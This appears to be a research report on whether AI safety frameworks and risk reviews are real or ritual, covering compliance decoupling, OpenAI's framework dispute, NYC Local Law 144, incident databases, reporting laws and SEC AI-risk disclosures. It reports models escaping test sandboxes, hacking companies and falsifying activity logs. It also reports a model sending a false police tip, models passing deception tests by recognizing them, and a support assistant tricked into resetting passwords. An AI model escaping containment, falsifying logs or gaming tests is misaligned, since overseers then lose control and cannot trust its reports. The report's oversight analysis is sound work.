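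The US audit regulator similarly warned auditors against following a checklist without considering the risks, according to *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting (Digest Summary)* (Howard, 2014). In 85% of the deficient control audits that its inspectors found in 2010, the auditors also lacked enough evidence for their opinion on the accounts. Auditors who trust a company's controls check its figures less, so a superficial look at the controls can weaken the whole audit.

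In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec added a motive for compliance that exists only on paper. American law often treats a company more leniently after misconduct if it had a compliance program, and courts can see that a program exists far more easily than they can tell whether it works. Suppose that a cosmetic program costs $1 million, a serious one costs $5 million, and either would save $3 million in expected penalties. The serious program is worth the extra $4 million only if the violations it prevents would have cost the company more than that.

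### Ignored policies and ineffective ones

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described two kinds of decoupling. An organization may adopt a policy and not follow it, or follow it faithfully without achieving its aim. They argued that the second kind is becoming more common because outside monitoring makes it harder to ignore a policy outright.

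A developer that promises to test every model for deception and then skips the test has ignored its policy, and an inspector could discover this by asking for the results. If the developer always runs the test, but its models recognize it and behave well, the policy is ineffective even though the developer follows it. An outside check of procedure, like the one Anthropic commissions, would find complete records, sincere staff and nothing wrong. Evidence from deployment might reveal the problem, but by then people are using the model.

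Stricter enforcement does little to improve an ineffective policy. Suppose a test catches 10% of deceptive models. If inspectors get developers to test all models instead of 60% of them, the share of deceptive models caught rises only from 6% to 10%. Customers might feel much safer knowing that developers test every model, although nine in ten deceptive models would still pass.

Rules can also be so lax that following them achieves little. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that the framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding measures to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' safety promises.

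### Do compliance programs reduce violations?

Research on older industries gives little reason to assume that a compliance program works just because it exists. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' ethics codes and training with their violations of workplace-safety law and found no sign that the programs reduced violations. Companies that have been in trouble may be more likely to adopt such programs, which could hide a real benefit.

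In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared changes in toxic emissions from US chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Some plants' owners had joined Responsible Care, a code of safety and environmental practice that the industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster. Those plants improved more slowly than the others. The program had no formal penalties for members that fell short, so some companies may have joined only for the reputation.

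Outside pressure seems to affect whether a company's written commitment is genuine or only symbolic. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment.

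### When every company gives the same warning

A disclosure can be true and still lose its value as a warning. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, examined the risks that American companies listed in their annual reports. Before the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in October 2011, whether a company mentioned cybersecurity was related to whether it later reported an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study that matches companies' AI risk statements to incidents, reports that the guidance then led companies to disclose the risk whatever their exposure, and that the link with later breaches weakened.

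Suppose hackers will breach 100 of 1,000 companies. If 300 companies disclose the risk and hackers breach 60 of them, the breach rate is 20% among those that disclose and about 6% among the rest. Now suppose 950 disclose, including 96 of the 100 that hackers will breach. The breach rate among those that disclose is then about 10%, the same as for all companies. Investors can no longer use the disclosure to tell which companies are at higher risk, even though each company's risk is unchanged.

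Companies have disclosed cybersecurity risks far more readily than actual breaches. Audit Analytics found that more than 90% of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, listed cybersecurity as a risk. But only 29 of the 84 breaches at SEC-registered companies in 2017 appeared in SEC filings.

Li and colleagues also found that the length of a company's cybersecurity disclosure was related to later incidents, so the details of a warning can still be informative after giving one has become routine. The same could happen with AI frameworks. As more laws require large developers to publish a framework, having one will no longer distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, and readers will have to compare what the frameworks contain.

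### How paperwork can change conduct

Written policies can also create duties, records and jobs for people who want the policy to succeed. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programs increased the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Training managers and evaluating them on diversity had the least effect. The broadest gains came when employers assigned responsibility for diversity, for example to a staff member or committee, and training also worked better at those workplaces. Employers under federal affirmative action rules typically put a manager in charge of compliance, and they also saw stronger effects from some programs. The legal duty seems to have given those programs a supporter inside the workplace.

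Allmendinger and colleagues cite two cases in which publicity had an effect. In one, Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017) compared American mines whose owners had to include their safety records in SEC filings with mines whose owners did not. Injuries at the mines covered by the requirement fell by more than a tenth relative to the others, even though anyone could already look up the records elsewhere.

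The other case concerns software that classifies faces by gender. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested three companies' systems after an earlier audit had published their error rates. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the earlier audit had not covered had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group. Both cases give good reason to publish measured results, but they are weaker evidence for publishing policies, because the companies were judged on numbers they could not word to their own advantage.

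A written threshold may have led OpenAI to devote substantial computing power to monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that once the company thought Astra might have reached the Critical level, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. According to the company, its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that treated its framework as a formality would have little reason to do this, although the Hugging Face break-in the month before may have been the stronger motive.

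Internal allies can also lose their positions. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Four signs of a ritual

In a working review, what staff examine depends on the danger, the result depends on what they find, the decision depends on the result, and later reviews change in response to past mistakes. Outsiders may be able to see when any of these connections is missing.

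| Sign of ritual | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content does not vary with exposure | Reviews of systems with different abilities and uses | The systems pose similar risks |
| Results are never adverse | Review results with problems that outsiders find | Staff fix problems before the final review |
| Decisions never change | Plans before the review with what the developer did | The plans were already cautious |
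| Nothing is revised after a failure | Versions of the framework before and after an incident | The failure was a known, accepted risk |

Gallagher's account of Google illustrates the problem of safety reporting that stays the same when the model changes. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied. The company later said that it had run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

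A run of clean reports becomes suspicious only when it is long. If one system in ten deserves a flag, honest and competent reviewers have a 35% chance of flagging none of 10 systems, but only a 4% chance of flagging none of 30. Few developers have released enough frontier models for this test to settle the question. But Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding those capabilities could have forced a commercially damaging slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

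Among the companies Gallagher covers, xAI is the clearest example of a result that did not change a decision. Its August 2025 framework barred deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified this by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even if that exception is sensible, xAI would have been more convincing if it had written the exception into the framework before it had a model that exceeded the limit.

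These signs are better at revealing policies that are ignored than policies that are followed but don't work. A developer could tailor its tests to each model, report some bad results and delay a few releases even if its models recognize the tests. In that case, revision after a failure is the most useful sign, because an incident may be the first evidence that the tests don't work. Developers could also fake the signs, for instance by reporting a minor problem in every review so that some results look adverse.

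### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require independent audits of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers software that employers use to evaluate job candidates and employees. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers must commission an audit every year, post a summary on their website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using the software. The city has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, with penalties starting at $500.

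The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Few employers publish an audit. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, didn't use the kind of software the law covers, or judged that theirs fell outside the legal definition.

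The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had handled complaints badly and reviewed companies inaccurately. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors examined 32 companies and identified 17 instances of possible noncompliance that the agency had missed. The agency had found one. If all of these instances were real violations, the agency detected only about 6% of violations.

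The city's reviews therefore almost never reached an adverse finding, and the state auditors' re-examination makes it unlikely that this was because most employers complied. Enforcement also didn't track candidates' exposure to the software. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings, and candidates can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. Employers that post no audit are harder to catch than those that post one, because the agency has no audit to check.

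We don't know whether audits change employers' decisions. The law attaches no consequence to a poor ratio, so an employer could comply fully and keep using a biased tool, which would make the law ineffective in Bromley and Powell's sense. The remaining sign, failure to revise, may not apply, because the agency has committed to adopting most of the audit's 13 recommendations. If its next reviews of similar companies find many more violations, the commitment was more than a formality.

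### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it had treated as having High cybersecurity capability, the level below Critical. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required. Such a breach could also have been illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about doing so.

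The dispute was over a table in the April 2025 version of the framework. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighboring description of the risk is of such a model getting around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both capabilities.

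Another part of the framework offers some support for OpenAI's position. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capability in any area. That entry might seem unnecessary if High cyber capability already triggered the safeguards. Critics could answer that it is still needed for biology, where the main table has no misalignment safeguards. On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better, because the list of requirements contains no condition about autonomy.

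OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions. It also acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in those tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

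OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. The system card reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of carrying out a whole attack without direction, but it makes the lack of a proper test more serious.

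OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. If the framework did require such safeguards, the monitoring fell short by OpenAI's own account.

The argument resumed in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Others thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston acknowledged that the level's vague definition left room for doubt, since it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity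 levels". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. On September 1, OpenAI said Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had evidently not designated either of the July models that way.

The break-in shows that protection against a company's own models during internal use, the subject of the dispute, was important. It does not prove that OpenAI violated its framework in February, because different models were involved. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools.

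By the four signs, OpenAI's reviews are more than compliance on paper. The company changed its cyber tests as models improved, rated a model High without being certain, later rated Astra Critical, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. It also announced a revision of its framework after the break-in, although it had known about the ambiguous wording for six months. The weakness in February was that OpenAI interpreted its own rule in the same document that announced the release. One of the two readings would have put the company in breach, and no outside body had the power to settle the question before the launch.

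A court may now examine OpenAI's conduct more broadly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. At that rate, a defendant with 1,000 violations would pay only $2.5 million, so a court order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

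## What do AI incident records capture and miss?

Accounting researchers can check control reports against restatements because companies have to publish their corrections. AI developers rarely have to tell the public about an incident, so anyone checking AI risk reviews against later failures depends mostly on databases compiled from news reports.

### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018. McGregor (2026) explains in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that its organizers chose the word "incident" because "accident" would leave out intended harms and "hazard" does not describe an event. AIID defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, which human editors review and group with others about the same incident.

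The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository works in a similar way. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes both as crowdsourced databases that filter public submissions and publish the results.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles into incidents, where AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Users can view each group separately.

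| Database | Who decides what goes in | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | 1,460 incidents, including near harms |
| AIAAIC | Human curators | 2,872 incidents when merged with AIID |
| AIM | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

AIM often counts an incident more than once. It processes news in four-day windows, so it may record a death and the lawsuit that follows as two incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

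AIID has fewer duplicates, but its entries vary enormously in scale. Of the 12 entries the same search found for 2025, most involved a single person or a safety test. Two described widespread problems and accounted for nearly all of the estimated 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases and counted 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, combined records of the same event, and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. Even so, about two-thirds of the incidents (6,129) came only from AIM and so depend on its automated reading of the news.

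### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If a given kind of incident has an 80% chance of passing each step, 26% of those incidents reach the database. At 50%, fewer than 2% do.

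An American chatbot's shocking answer is likely to be recorded, because the user can post it online and journalists already know the company. A credit-scoring system that penalizes certain neighborhoods in a non-English-speaking country may never be recorded, since each applicant sees only a rejection. AIID's contributors mostly submit articles they happen to read, and 123 named people sent in 84% of its submissions, so a few people's reading habits influence its contents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

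Self-driving cars provide a rare test of news-based records, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with AIID's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. AIID's monthly count peaked at 4 and the state's at 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20. Some of the mismatch probably arises because AIID also includes human-supervised Teslas and cars in other states. But a researcher with only AIID's counts would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising or falling.

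### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

An incident count depends on how often people use a system, how often a use causes harm and how many harms get reported. Suppose people use a chatbot one million times in one year and four million times in the next, while the share of uses that cause harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Harmful uses rise from 1,000 to 2,000. If journalists also become more interested and report 3% of these cases instead of 1%, the recorded count rises from 10 to 60, even though each use is half as likely to cause harm.

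Something similar may have happened with real chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded harmfully in roughly 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

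That fall depends on OpenAI's own figures for how often successive versions of ChatGPT responded badly, and the researchers applied those figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI measured these rates on especially challenging conversations, so both percentages are probably too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for rough margins of error, the researchers estimated a 59% chance that use had risen while harm per use had fallen.

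Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how often a product is used, and for most AI products nobody outside the developer knows this. California collects self-driving mileage, which Abraham and colleagues used to calculate a rate. The number of self-driving incidents in AIID stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the rate per million miles fell, though the fall was not statistically significant. For deepfakes, the researchers had to estimate use from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

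### Harms that surface late

Some harms take years to reach a database. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added a Kansas police officer's misuse of a license-plate reader, which local news had covered in 2022. That month it also added an October 2024 knife attack on three children in Zurich. The attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan it, which became public through the indictment. In Abraham and colleagues' data, self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to be reported, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

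The newest model will therefore tend to have the fewest recorded incidents. A fair comparison would count the incidents known at the same interval after each model's release, such as one year, but few frontier models stay in use unchanged for that long.

### Failures inside laboratories

A failure during training or testing may have no victim who knows about it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. At that point, only OpenAI and Anthropic had ever reported models escaping containment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The earlier lack of reports was therefore poor evidence that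 other laboratories had avoided such failures.

Developers may delay disclosing incidents they know about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

In other cases, the developer does not know that an incident has happened. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A legal deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have covered only the last few days of that delay.

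### Who must report, and to whom

According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), the United States has no broad federal law requiring developers to disclose dangerous model behavior. The main legal duties to disclose come from a few states and the European Union.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
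| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement in urgent cases |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring | 15 days at most; less for the gravest cases | National authorities |
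| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

None of these laws requires the reports to be made public. New York exempts them from its public-records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53, so no auditor checks whether developers report what they should.

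The American thresholds are high. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A critical safety incident also includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that results in death or injury. A model that escaped and did $10 million of damage without hurting anyone would probably fall below the threshold. Fischer and Presta describe California's definition as essentially the same and conclude that no known breakout has clearly met it.

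The EU definition is broader and includes death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply, including how quickly to report different kinds of harm. It also calls for monitoring models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyze the data.

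Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach met the EU definition of a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably excludes it, and note that the European Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the breach, but the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The EU is also investigating Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models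 that escape from tests.

### GovAI's case for wider reporting

Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public learned of the recent breakouts from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that were hacked and the developers themselves. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, concludes from this that the laws have important gaps.

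The main example is the Hugging Face breach. At a hearing on August 10, a senior official in California's emergency services office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law covers dangerous deception by a model but excludes behavior during safety evaluations. The office later added that the law was never meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

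GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, better ways to trace an agent to its source, and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong. Federal agencies adopted part of this approach in voluntary guidance in October. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers any significant uninstructed action by an agent that gets past its operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

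The strongest objection to wider reporting duties is that they could make developers less candid. A frank report can help a plaintiff show what a company knew and when. Similarly, among companies that restated their accounts, those that had disclosed weaknesses in their financial controls faced more lawsuits. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early. Wei and Heim point to aviation, where the regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which cannot punish airlines. They argue that one system can rarely both encourage candor and penalize failures, so regulators may need two.

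### Which questions about reviews the records can answer

Incident records are most useful for working back from a known failure. A researcher can take a well-documented incident, find the review of the model involved and check whether it warned of that kind of harm. Rice and Weber used a similar method on companies that had restated their accounts. This method would estimate the reviews' sensitivity, but only for failures that make the news. If reviewers are better at anticipating dramatic failures than slow or hidden ones, the estimate would be too high for failures overall. The researcher also needs to know which version of the model was involved. AIID's title for the Zurich attack, for example, names ChatGPT without a version.

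The databases cannot show how often models fail after a clean report. A model with no entries may have behaved well, had few users or harmed people who never learned that AI was involved. For the same reason, researchers cannot safely assume that a risk flagged in a review was a false alarm just because no incident was recorded. They also can't use incident counts to rank developers unless the developers disclose how much people use their models.

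Changes over time are somewhat easier to interpret, because a constant bias affects each period equally. But developers searched harder for breakouts and disclosed more of them after July 2026, so a rise in recorded laboratory incidents since then does not show that reviews have become worse at preventing them.

California's rules for testing self-driving cars come closer to providing the data that a study of risk reviews would need. Companies must report every collision, however minor, along with the miles they drive, so an outsider can calculate a collision rate for each company. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require developers to report how many conversations each model version had and how many went wrong.

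## Do companies' stated AI risks match the harms that follow?

Companies often disclose the general type of a technical failure before it happens, but almost never do so for harms to society. Publicly traded companies in the United States must describe their material risks to investors every year, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with later AI incidents and found that in 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed the general type of harm. Few companies described the particular danger, and hardly any mentioned the incident afterwards.

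### Matching incidents to filings

The researchers identified the organizations that had provided or used the AI system in each of their 9,001 merged incidents. In 2,230 incidents, at least one of these organizations was a company that files reports with the SEC. The researchers kept the 1,901 incidents for which such a company had filed an annual report before the incident and an annual or quarterly report after it.

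They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and picked out the passages that mentioned AI. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, then sorted the passages and the incidents into the same 24 risk types, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities and false information. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of earlier lists of AI risks. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and largely agreed with the model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

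In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

| | Type disclosed before the incident | Type not disclosed before | Total |
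|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 | 944 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 | 957 |
| Total | 852 (44.8%) | 1,049 (55.2%) | 1,901 |

In 950 cases (50%), the company disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident.

The 44.8% is a kind of sensitivity, and it is higher than the 16% to 32% that accounting researchers found for control reports. The two are not equivalent, because an auditor who reports a material weakness has found a flaw in one company's controls, while a company can list many AI risks without having looked for any of them. Like Rice and Weber's study of restatements, this study starts from known failures, so it does not show how often companies disclosed a risk and no incident followed.

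How often companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand depended heavily on the kind of harm, and also on the company's role. They had disclosed it in 62% of the 796 system failures, in which an AI system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They had disclosed it in only 1% of the 169 social harms, which include disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the type of risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only used it.

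### Could the matches be luck?

If a company lists many AI risks, some will match its incidents by chance. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues took each company's incidents in a given year, shuffled the risk types among them, and recounted the matches. They repeated this 1,000 times.

Suppose a company has ten incidents in one year, six system failures and four social harms. It had disclosed the risk types of five of the failures and none of the social harms, so the observed shares of incidents with disclosed risk types are 83% and 0%. If a researcher randomly shuffles the ten risk types among the incidents, each incident has a 50% chance of receiving a disclosed type, so chance alone would produce a rate of 50% on average for both groups.

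| Incidents whose type the company had disclosed | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 54% | 62% |
| Social harms | 29% | 1% |
| All incidents | 45% | 45% |

The agreement in the last row is nearly automatic because shuffling only rearranges the same risk types among the same company's incidents. The total can barely change unless the company alters its disclosures during the year. The agreement therefore does not mean that the filings as a whole are no better than guesswork.

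Companies had disclosed the type of only about two of the 169 social harms beforehand. That is far too few to be bad luck, since about 49 would have matched by chance. The gap between system failures and social harms also appears within individual companies. Alphabet had disclosed the type of 66% of its system failures but none of its social harms, and the figures for Microsoft were 60% and none. Since almost every company omits social harms, an investor can't take the omission as a sign that a particular company is unlikely to cause them.

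For system failures, the disclosures matched what happened only eight percentage points more often than expected by chance. Most of the 62% therefore reflects how many risks the companies listed and which companies had the failures. The filings contain some information about which kinds of harm will follow, but much less than the 62% suggests.

The test may underrate companies with one dominant risk. If all of a company's incidents in a year are of the same type, shuffling changes nothing, and the company gets no credit for identifying its main risk. This may be true of Tesla, which had disclosed the type of risk involved in 93% of its incidents, largely because it warned early about crashes involving its driver-assistance features.

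### More warnings since ChatGPT

The share of incidents whose risk type companies disclosed neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become better at anticipating harm, or they may be listing more risks.

The timing suggests that longer lists explain much of the change. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 57% by the third quarter of 2026. Only one company had disclosed the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons by the end of 2022, compared with 45% in 2026.

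Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times that a company disclosed a type of risk for the first time. More than a quarter were in the first three months of 2024, when companies filed their first full round of annual reports since ChatGPT's release. Only 6% came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Companies seem to have responded more to general concern about AI than to their own failures, much as they did when the SEC issued its cybersecurity guidance in 2011.

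The longer lists may also be less useful for telling companies apart, as happened with cybersecurity. Checking this would require comparing how often incidents follow when a company discloses a risk with how often they follow when it does not. The researchers have released their data, which would allow a rough comparison. It would have to be between different risks at the same company, because large technology companies probably disclose more risks and have more incidents than others.

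### What counts as a match

Matching companies' warnings to later harms by risk type is lenient. In January 2023, Microsoft warned investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed". The researchers counted this as advance disclosure of a failure in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot made things up in long conversations. The warning was correct, but it was broad enough to cover almost any failure of almost any AI system.

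Tesla was more specific, telling investors in February 2021 that its vehicles had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more deaths and injuries. A Tesla using its Autopilot system later crashed into five police officers.

Opus and a second language model read a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident. Both models judged that the company's warning described the harm in 89 cases. By Opus's count, 46 of those warnings were about the same kind of system or use, and the other 43 were general statements about the company's AI or concerned another system. If the sample is typical, companies had given a warning that specific before about 22% of all 1,901 incidents.

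Companies still missed 42% of incidents when the researchers matched risks by seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and 26% when a disclosure of any harm from AI counted as a match. The broad categories hide the problem with social harms, since a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to the news media.

### What companies disclose afterwards

Companies rarely add an AI risk to their filings after an incident involving that risk. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type the company had not disclosed beforehand, only 99 (9%) led the company to disclose it in the next filing.

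Companies that had already disclosed the risk seldom added to what they had written about it after an incident. In 378 of those 845 cases they left the passage unchanged, and in another 368 they edited it without adding anything about the type of risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%, led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. In July 2022, for example, Tesla revised its disclosure after a fatal crash to mention its Full Self-Driving feature.

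Meta's response to an attack in 2026 was more typical. In January, it had warned investors about security weaknesses in its AI systems. In April, hackers began taking over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords. Meta revised the warning in its next filing but added nothing about this type of risk.

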